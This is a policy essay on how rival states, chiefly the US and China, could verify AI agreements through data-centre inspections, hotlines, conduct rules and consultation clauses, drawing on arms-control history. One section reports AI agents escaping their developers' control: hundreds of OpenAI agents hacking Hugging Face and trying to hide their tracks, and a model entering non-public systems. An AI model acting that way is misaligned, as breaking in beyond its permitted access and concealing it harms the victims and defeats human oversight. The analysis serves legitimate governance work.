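*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances would be possible in under two years. Ordinary fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them. Cameras inside the building are already standard, though international inspectors would probably want to install their own. But a hall of chips looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

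Monitors need evidence from the computation itself to tell the two apart. One method is to have the developer keep a record of the run, then repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a small, separate group of computers that both sides have secured. If 5 percent of the parts were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false part about 95 percent of the time. Monitors would still need to measure power use, because the developer could leave other work out of the record. Baker and colleagues add that researchers do not yet have good tests for code and data designed to cheat such a check.

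Monitors could also attach network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and compare that traffic with the declared work. Some taps would work with existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Functions built into the chips could reveal more, but each government would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, which might be in the rival's country.

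Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, each able to verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: functions built into the chips, network taps and sensors. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The researchers expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. For now, governments would have to rely mostly on people, so the results would depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

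Even with perfect checks, inspectors could settle only technical questions. They might confirm that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but someone would still have to judge whether a model trained with that much compute was dangerous. That judgment is harder if, as Arnold argues, better algorithms make compute a poor measure of progress.

### Why a state might refuse inspectors with nothing to hide

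Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must meet two requirements that often conflict. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

In their model, a state can arm in secret at a cost of k and succeeds in each period with probability λ. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ, which rises as the state opens up to monitoring. G is how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught. S is the most its rival could offer it for staying honest. If we ignore the discount for one period's delay, the state keeps the deal when [λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

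Suppose that λ is 0.1, k is 5 and S is 50. Monitoring then has to catch a failed attempt at least 44 percent of the time if G is 300, and at least 89 percent of the time if G is 500. Suppose also that once τ passes 0.7, inspectors learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is then possible if G is 300 but not if G is 500. An AI system that promised dominance would be a very large prize, so a deal about it would need very close monitoring.

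Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The service had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam from coups and assassins. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

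Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This rule would discourage stalling, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq. A government that turned inspectors away from a data centre might be hiding a dangerous run, but it might also be protecting model weights or a military customer's files, or trying to conceal that it was behind in AI. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks were.

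Debs and Monteiro think inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators proved it after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, and no government would grant a rival that much access in peacetime.

### What monitoring would add for an attacker

Attackers can find a large data centre without the help of inspectors. An Iranian video threatening the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi included a satellite view of it, so formally declaring the site would have added little to the danger of a missile attack.

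Letting inspectors inside would reveal more to a rival. On a large campus, they might learn which hall held the disputed run, when it would finish, and which equipment the owner would struggle to replace. They would also meet the staff, whom the inspectors' government might later try to recruit. The monitoring devices create a further risk because they are connected to the chips and were made partly by people outside the company.

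This information would help a covert saboteur much more than a bomber, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to prefer covert methods. Their scheme depends on rivals being able to disable each other's projects, so they may even welcome some exposure. But a state that wants monitoring to replace sabotage has to keep that exposure small.

The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a model. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. Its later proposal limited the most intrusive inspections to a single production site. Inspectors there would use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without learning the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under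 this plan, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

A device at a data centre could similarly report only whether the work matched the declaration, without giving a foreign government any code, data or model weights. Baker and colleagues want all parties to examine such devices closely and limit what the devices can do. If a device could also stop the chips, several parties should have to approve its use. Otherwise, one government could use the device to sabotage another's run.

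Monitoring would also save time, which could matter more to a worried government than certainty. In the hypothetical case with 11 days to decide, inspectors who determined the site's purpose in two days would leave nine for talks. To work that quickly, they would need agreed access and tested equipment long before the crisis.

### India and Pakistan's lists

India and Pakistan have accepted part of this risk for decades. Each January they exchange the coordinates of their nuclear sites under an agreement not to attack them. The agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, and has no exceptions.

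Fear of a preventive strike led Pakistan to seek the agreement. Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 made Pakistan worry about its own facilities (Akhtar and Neog, *Through the Sands of Time*, 2024). In 1984 it reportedly received intelligence that India and Israel might attack its nuclear site at Kahuta. India in turn feared that Pakistan would use its new American fighter jets against Indian installations.

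India and Pakistan most recently exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts this as the 35th exchange in a row. Less than a year earlier, the two countries had attacked each other with drones and aircraft after 26 civilians were killed in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. India suspended a treaty on sharing river water during that crisis, but both governments continued to exchange the lists.

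No nuclear facility was harmed in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, according to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. After social media posts claimed that India had hit nuclear facilities in Pakistan, an Indian air marshal denied any strike on the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan has a nuclear installation. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, knew of no radiation leak, though a strike nearby might not have caused one.

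The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* describes American alarm over an alleged Indian strike on an air base near the organisation that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. A list of protected buildings cannot stop a country from dangerously misreading an attack on something nearby.

India and Pakistan have shown that rivals can exchange the coordinates of sensitive sites for decades without the lists leading to attacks. It is harder to tell whether the agreement caused the restraint. NTI gives much of the credit to fear of radioactive fallout, which could spread across both countries. An attack on a data centre would cause no fallout, so a similar promise about AI would lack that deterrent. Both countries also already have nuclear weapons, so neither can hope to stop the other from getting them, whereas a government worried about a training run may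 still hope to stop it.

The lists give little reassurance about what happens at the sites. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and Akhtar and Neog point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the lists are complete. They credit the agreement's survival partly to its narrow scope and warn against expanding it. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could begin with a list of data centres and a promise not to attack them, and negotiate inspections separately. The promise would be hardest to keep if one country thought a listed site in the other was about to produce a decisive model.

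### Who would do the monitoring

If governments did agree to inspections, they could staff a centre together, hire a neutral inspectorate or visit each other's sites.

The Joint Data Exchange Center, a missile-warning centre planned for Moscow, is the closest precedent for a joint centre. The United States and Russia agreed on the idea in 1998 and signed a memorandum in June 2000. An American and a Russian head would have had equal authority, and their officers would have tried to resolve any ambiguous signal on the spot. The memorandum (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center*, 2000) let each side supply processed data without naming the source, and barred construction until the two governments had agreed who would pay for any damage.

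That condition held up the project. In 2001 a Pentagon official said Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction, according to an archived Fox News article (2015). American officials feared setting a precedent for other projects. Lawyers for the two countries were still negotiating in June 2008, according to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). In discussing liability, an American negotiator gave the example of a drunken visitor who destroyed computers. By the end of the day, the Russian lawyers had provisionally accepted most of the liability terms, but not the protection for American contractors. The memorandum's ten-year term expired in 2010.

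These disputes look too small to have stopped a project both governments badly wanted. The two governments had already settled similar questions in 2006 for plutonium disposal, a more contentious project. *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (Arms Control Today, 2007) reports a deeper objection. Two unnamed Russian officials said Moscow would oppose revealing sensitive information about its warning systems if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland. They feared that information shared to prevent a false alarm would also help an opponent, the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe.

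Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted that the centre would have worked even if it had opened. According to Fox News, he argued that Russia would not rely on information from the United States in a tense period, and that the United States should help Russia repair its own warning system. A joint centre for AI would face the same problem if each government supplied its own readings. To avoid this, the readings would have to come from instruments that both sides had examined. The governments would also need to settle tax and liability before announcing an opening date.

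A neutral inspectorate could enter a site, check the declaration and tell the rival only whether the owner had complied. In principle, this would verify compliance without exposing the site. But both governments would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the other side had not planted spies among them, as the CIA did in Iraq. An inspectorate for AI would probably have to recruit many of its experts from American and Chinese companies and universities, which would make both harder to believe.

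Mutual visits don't require trust in a third party, since each government sends its own people. But they expose the most about a site, because the visitors report to the government that might attack it. Visits may therefore work better for occasional disputes than for routine monitoring. A neutral team could do the daily monitoring with instruments both governments had examined, and the worried government could send its own inspectors only when a reading looked wrong.

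### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has tested Anthropic's models by agreement with the company. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, have both tested OpenAI's.

METR has worked with two competing companies, which is some evidence that rivals would accept a neutral inspectorate. It is weaker evidence that a company would open its data centres, because evaluators can often test a model without entering the building where it runs.

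Inspectors from a rival state would be much harder to admit than these evaluators, whom the companies chose to work with. A foreign inspector would answer to a government that might want to copy the model or disable the data centre, and a company could do little if he passed on what he saw. Redactions in the inspectors' reports would be another difficulty. The public may accept that a company has removed a trade secret, but a worried government might suspect that the missing lines described the ability it feared.

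Another difference is that the evaluators assess what a model can do, while inspectors from a rival state would have to establish that a building's chips were doing only the declared work. An organisation like METR might help by testing a finished model and telling both governments whether its abilities match those declared. To be useful in a crisis, it would need permission to report to the foreign government directly and quickly.

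### Sites that nobody has declared

Monitoring can only clear the sites that inspectors know about. The government in the earlier example would strike if it put the chance of a real bid for dominance above 0.4. Suppose it starts at 0.5, made up of a 0.35 chance of a bid at a declared site and a 0.15 chance of one at a hidden site. If inspectors reliably clear every declared site, the overall chance falls to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, and the government waits. If it had started with 0.1 for declared sites and 0.4 for hidden ones, the same inspections would lower the chance only to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which is still above the level at which it would strike.

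A state that suspects its rival of hiding an AI project could attack the declared sites or the rival's chip supply in the hope of slowing that project, even if it didn't know where the hidden site was. A rival with no secret site would then suffer an attack because it could not prove that it had none.

Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres, and large numbers of chips spread across many places, as a separate problem, which devices at declared sites cannot solve. Chip records may show that some chips are missing, and whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence may show where they went. MIRI's draft treaty adds power monitoring and inspections of suspected sites to these methods. Monitoring declared sites would still help by freeing intelligence officers to look elsewhere. It would be most useful while leading models still need very large data centres, since smaller sites are easier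 to hide.

### Measuring the risk and the reassurance

Researchers could test both sides of this argument at a working data centre before involving a rival. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for red teams, which try to defeat a safeguard so that its designers can repair it. Two allied governments could run a trial in which one prepares 40 workloads, half of them falsely declared, and the other's inspectors try to pick out the false ones using the proposed instruments.

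Two more teams would plan, on paper only, how to disrupt the same site. One would have only satellite images and public records, while the other would also have everything the inspectors had learned. Independent judges would compare the plans without knowing which team had written which. If the inspectors caught nearly all the false declarations and their information hardly improved the second plan, a rival would have much less reason to fear monitoring. If the second plan was far better, designers could remove one type of information at a time and see whether the inspectors could still catch false declarations.

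The allies would need a separate exercise to test whether they could find hidden sites. One ally could move several thousand chips to an undeclared site, and the other could try to find them using chip records, interviews and its own intelligence. How long the search took would matter as much as whether it succeeded, because finding a site after 60 days would not help against a training run that finished in 21.

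## Would rivals use a hotline and keep to rules of conduct?

A government that finds a suspicious data centre could ask its owner what the site is for, which is much quicker than investigating. Asking works only if someone answers and the caller has some reason to believe the reply. American and Soviet leaders answered each other in several crises, but Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered. The new US-China channel for AI incidents has few published rules so far.

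### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement. He later broadcast his acceptance of the final terms on Moscow radio because diplomatic messages were so slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

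The hotline used teleprinters, not telephones. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Written messages reduced the risk of hasty remarks and interpreting errors, and gave leaders time to consult advisers before replying. Operators sent a test message every hour to find any faults before a crisis.

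Leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier launched aircraft to help it. Soviet forces nearby could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American attack on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's explanation was easy to check because Soviet forces could see the aircraft.

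Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved an American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting stopped that day, but the exchange shows that rivals can use a hotline to threaten each other as well as to reassure.

The two governments used the line again during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter did not believe, and the Soviet troops stayed. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a newer link for cyber incidents, which runs through the Risk Reduction Centers, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied interfering. The 1979 and 2016 messages both arrived,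 but neither cleared up a misunderstanding, because the United States thought it already knew what the other side was doing.

### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. Governments build hotlines for accidents that look like attacks. But when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

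On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The United States and China agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but it did not ensure that they would talk when tensions rose. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks, including those on safety at sea, because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Soon afterwards the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked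 for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Military talks resumed only after the two presidents met that November.

Analysts explain these refusals in different ways. Chinese officers and diplomats may be unable to speak for their government until senior leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. Beijing may also use silence to show displeasure, or it may fear that better safety arrangements would encourage more American patrols near its coast. If the first explanation is right, a government could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what its duty officers may say. The other two are matters of policy that better equipment or procedures would not change.

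China has taken some important calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021. These calls are among the closest precedents for calming a rival that fears a strike. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it was considering acting first, so it is unclear whether the calls averted anything.

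### Whether hotlines change what governments do

Most research on hotlines consists of historical case studies. Historians can show that leaders used a hotline, and sometimes that a message reassured them, but not what would have happened without it. Comparing crises with and without hotlines would not show whether they help either, because governments that install one usually want to avoid war already, and a leader who uses it in a crisis is often looking for a way out. In a simple comparison, the effects of their caution would look like effects of the hotline.

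The cases better support the narrower claim that a hotline helps when one government knows something that would calm the other and the other can check it. The message about the Liberty met both conditions, while Brezhnev's reply about Afghanistan met neither.

A hotline can save a government some of the days it has to decide whether to strike, but it doesn't add any, because the training run still ends on the same date and a strike still takes as long to prepare. In the hypothetical case with 11 days to decide, a call could bring an answer on the first day. If the rival only says that the site is a commercial cloud service, the government still has to find evidence for that, but it could use the other ten days to arrange a visit.

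### The incidents-at-sea agreement

Rules of conduct are meant to prevent the kind of incident that would make a hotline call necessary. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed weapons at each other. An American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas in May 1972.

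The agreement gave captains and pilots these main rules:

- Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay well clear of each other's formations.
- A ship that is watching another must not hinder or endanger it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights onto their bridges.
- Pilots must not simulate attacks on ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
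- Each side must announce activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead.

The two navies also adopted special signals that let a captain tell the other crew what his ship was about to do. After an incident, each navy reported it to the other through naval attachés at the embassies, without first going through diplomats. Senior officers met every year, away from the press, to review the incidents using photographs and ships' logs. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect civilian ships.

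The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail, so each could go on doing what the other disliked as long as it took more care. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the United States refused, and the final text left much to captains' judgement.

Commonly quoted American figures put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the mid-1970s. This fall of about 60 percent does not measure the effect of the agreement, because officers had to judge what counted as serious, relations were improving generally, and the American fleet shrank as the Vietnam War ended. If the ships had 1,000 close encounters a year before the agreement and 600 afterwards, for example, the rate of serious incidents would have fallen by a third, from 10 per 100 encounters to fewer than 7.

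The agreement probably helped. It banned the manoeuvres that had caused collisions, and the navies kept holding their annual reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in 1983. If good relations had been the whole cause, officers would have had little reason to keep meeting when relations collapsed. Britain, France and several other countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow.

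The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked less well when one side meant to confront the other. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, 17 months after the signing, Soviet ships in the Mediterranean rehearsed attacks on American carriers. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The collisions arose from a disagreement over whether the American ships had a right to be there, not from a loss of control or a misread signal. The two governments settled the question in 1989 by adopting a common reading of the law on passage through coastal waters.

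### The weaker rules between American and Chinese forces

Godek and Elmgren base their proposed AI dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which set up meetings about safety at sea but gave captains and pilots no rules. The agreement was already in force at the time of the Hainan collision. In 2014 the two defence ministries added two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on conduct when their ships meet. They extended the rules on conduct to aircraft in 2015.

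The 2014 rules resemble those of 1972 but are voluntary, and they do not cover China's coast guard or the fishing boats that serve as its maritime militia. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before.

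Unclear rules were probably not the main cause, since China objects to the American patrols themselves. The Soviet navy sailed near the coasts of the United States and its allies, so it needed the same freedom as the American navy. China had fewer patrols of its own to protect when it signed the 2014 memoranda. The United States and China are more evenly placed in AI, since both own large data centres they want to keep safe. But if one has a long lead, it gains more than the other from a rule that protects data centres.

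### What rules of conduct for AI might say

The naval rules suggest some equivalents for AI. A rule can reassure the other side only if that side can see a breach and tell who committed it, preferably before deciding whether to strike.

| Possible rule | Naval parallel | Could the other side see a breach? | Could it tell who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion into the networks of declared training sites | Keeping clear of formations | Sometimes, often weeks later | With difficulty |
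| No hidden code that could cut a site's power or cooling | No aiming of weapons | Only if the owner finds the code | With difficulty |
| Prompt warning when an AI agent escapes | Reports of collisions | Yes, if the victim finds the agent first | Usually, with the developer's records |
| A signed digital label on agents under test | Special signals | Only after tracing an unlabelled agent | Yes, if the label is there |
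| Human approval of any damaging cyberattack | None | No | No |
| A yearly review of incidents | Annual navy meetings | Yes | Yes |

The first rule would conflict with espionage. The United States and China are unlikely to stop spying on each other's AI companies, and supporters of MAIM count on them to continue. The governments might agree more easily to ban only disruption, but an intruder who breaks in to copy files can often use the same access to shut machines down. A data centre owner who finds foreign code in the cooling system may have to guess its purpose, whereas a captain can see a gun pointed at his ship.

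Identifying an intruder also takes longer than identifying a warship, whose flag and number show in a photograph, because the intruder can work through computers rented or stolen in other countries. If investigators needed 30 days to trace an intrusion, a training run with 21 days left would end before they finished. The accuser might also have to reveal how its spies knew who was responsible. A ban would still give officials a reason to discuss a suspected breach, but neither government could rely on it when time was short.

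The promise to warn of an escape is the most useful rule in the table, because the side that must give the warning usually has the best information. But the promise would need careful wording. Suppose a government promised to warn within 24 hours of learning that an agent had entered a foreign system. To show a breach, the victim would need to know when the government learned of the escape. Companies will often know first, and Lim and Kok note that the private sector has no part in the alert system the United States proposed. Unless developers had to report escapes at once, a government could keep its promise and still warn far too late.

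Other suggestions are harder to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to keep consequential cyberattacks under human control. An intrusion into a nuclear system might leave traces, but a victim cannot tell from a cyberattack whether a person approved it.

### When an accident looks like an attack

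AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, have already broken into systems outside their developers' control. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Lim and Kok, and investigations found that the agents had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI also said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins by its models. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) compares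 these tests to a guided missile that veers off course after launch.

The Hugging Face case also shows how hard it is to infer purpose from behaviour. The company first tried to analyse the break-in with American AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an attack from a response to one (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face then used an open-source Chinese model.

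If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders running on an American company's software and hiding their tracks. They would expect an attack by the American government to look much the same. OpenAI could use records of the task it had set to show that this was not such an attack, but only if Chinese officials saw and believed them.

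A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim discovers the intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects the other side to report 60 percent of real accidents before the victim finds them, and to use an early report as cover for 10 percent of attacks. An early report then raises the estimated chance of an accident from 50 percent to about 86 percent, while silence until the victim complains lowers it to about 31 percent. An excuse offered after the complaint barely changes the estimate, because a guilty government would offer the same one.

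A hotline therefore makes silence more suspicious. Without one, a government that hears nothing may assume its rival had nobody to call. With one, an accident could look deliberate if a company spends three weeks investigating it before telling its own government.

A country's own use of AI can also cause a false alarm. Biddle, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. No AI system had escaped, and China would have had nothing to report. A hotline would have helped only if American officials had used it to ask China about the ship and had been willing to believe a denial.

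### The US-China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentioned AI only in general terms.

Six days later each government published its own text. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's current name for AI. The White House said the next exchange in the accompanying dialogue would take place by November, and the State Council said it would take place in November.

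The difference in names may be harmless, since the American government uses "superintelligence" for AI generally. But elsewhere the word usually means AI far beyond human ability, so an official who did not want to report an embarrassing failure could argue that the model was too ordinary to count. A shared list of reportable incidents would rule out that argument.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. She points out that they have no means of enforcement or verification, and that they neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power between the two countries. They could still reduce the risk of accidental escalation, which China named as a danger of military AI in a 2021 position paper.

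Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them, and to be able to alert each other directly to a serious incident. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

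The public statements still lack the main operating rules. EconoTimes finds nothing on who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert. Each gap resembles an earlier failure. If no staff are named, a call may go unanswered, as in 2001. Without a reporting threshold, each government can decide that its own accident was too small to mention. If nobody has a duty to respond, a government can receive a warning and stay silent while the other prepares for the worst.

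Christopher LaRoche makes a similar criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. He cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, and argues that the United States and China still haven't agreed on which incidents call for a notice or how to respond. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, suggests named contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, which he thinks the two countries could set up without first building strategic trust. The IAPS and Lawfare proposals described earlier would also supply some of the missing rules.

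It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

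Bessent presented the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions as a major achievement in his account of the summit. AsiaOne mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the opening of the channel. The leaders' conversation may have served as the November exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, the governments have not published a procedure that a duty officer could follow. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

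### Why a line for accidents may not settle a dispute

The published texts provide for a channel to discuss incidents. A rival's training run that is on schedule and under control is not an incident in any ordinary sense, although it may be what a government fears most. A government could define the word more broadly, but the other side would have no duty to accept that definition or to answer.

The two kinds of call also differ in who has to speak first. After an accident, the government responsible usually does. In a dispute over a project, the worried government makes the call, and the project's owner may prefer to say nothing. An engineer could explain how an agent got out of a test, but only a political leader could promise to delay a run or admit inspectors, and the worried government would want to know whether the leader meant it.

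Bessent and He are economic officials, and the two governments separately plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If the economic officials run the AI channel, a warning about an escaped model could reach people who have no part in planning a strike. They would have to pass it quickly to the armed forces, much as Norway's rocket notice should have reached Russia's radar crews. A channel tied to economic talks might also be disrupted if those talks break down, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

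An accident line could still help with disputes indirectly, because officials who had handled a few small incidents together would know which records their counterparts found convincing. The governments could then add a category for questions about a declared site, with a deadline for answers and a list of acceptable evidence. The incidents-at-sea agreement is some precedent for this, since the two navies added protection for civilian ships after a year, but they never extended it to cover whether the other side's ships should be there at all.

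### What use of the channel would count as evidence

Regular drills would test a hotline better than an opening ceremony or an exchange of greetings, which would show only that the equipment worked. If each side called the other 20 times a year without notice, a side that usually answered only 80 percent of calls would have about a 1 percent chance of answering all 20. But drills cannot show whether a government will answer when it is angry, and anger was part of the problem in 2022 and 2023.

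A better sign would be a warning that the sender had reason to withhold. If the United States told China about an escaped agent before any Chinese victim had noticed it, American officials would be admitting a failure they might have hidden. The two sides could record when the developer found the escape, when its government sent the warning, when the other side replied, and whether later evidence confirmed the account. A record of accurate warnings about minor accidents would make later warnings more credible.

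Using the AI channel during an unrelated dispute would be even stronger evidence. The United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders still met, but a chip dispute is a mild test. If China cancelled other military talks because of Taiwan but kept answering the AI channel, it would be treating the channel more the way the Soviet navy treated its annual reviews.

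None of this would show that the channel could stop a preventive strike. That would take a case in which a government asked about a project it feared, got an answer it could check in time, and called off preparations it had already begun. Outsiders might learn of such a case only decades later, from archives. Until then, they could at most observe whether governments use the channel to ask about each other's training sites and how long replies take.

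## Would a consultation period hold, and would it give enough time?

A government can use an incident channel to ask about a training run that worries it, but the other state doesn't have to keep talking, and the worried government can still strike. A consultation clause would bind both for a fixed number of days. The worried government would promise not to strike, and the state whose work is in dispute would promise to answer questions. Both would have to keep their promises in a crisis, and the talks would have to end before the training run did.

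### What the clause has to settle

Two older agreements could serve as models. In the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973), the United States and the Soviet Union promised to begin "urgent consultations" whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear conflict. The Vienna Document, a set of military confidence-building measures from 1990, lets any of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ask another to explain unusual troop movements. The last column of the table is an invented clause for AI.

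| | 1973 agreement | Vienna Document | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | Either party | Any member state | Either party |
| Deadline for a reply | None, though talks must begin immediately | 48 hours, then a meeting within another 48 | 48 hours |
| Evidence | Nothing specified | A stated cause of concern, and answers to the questions | Power readings, records of the run and an inspection |
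| Whether the activity stops | No | No | Yes, from the day of the complaint |
| When time runs out | Nothing specified | Member states may meet and recommend steps | Either party may act after giving its reasons |

The last row is the hardest to write. If the promise not to strike ends on day 45, a government that does nothing on day 46 may look as if it has backed down, so the deadline could lead to war. If the promise has no end date, the builder could keep talking until the run was finished. The 1973 agreement avoids this choice by preserving each country's right to defend itself, so it does little to restrain a party that believes it is in danger.

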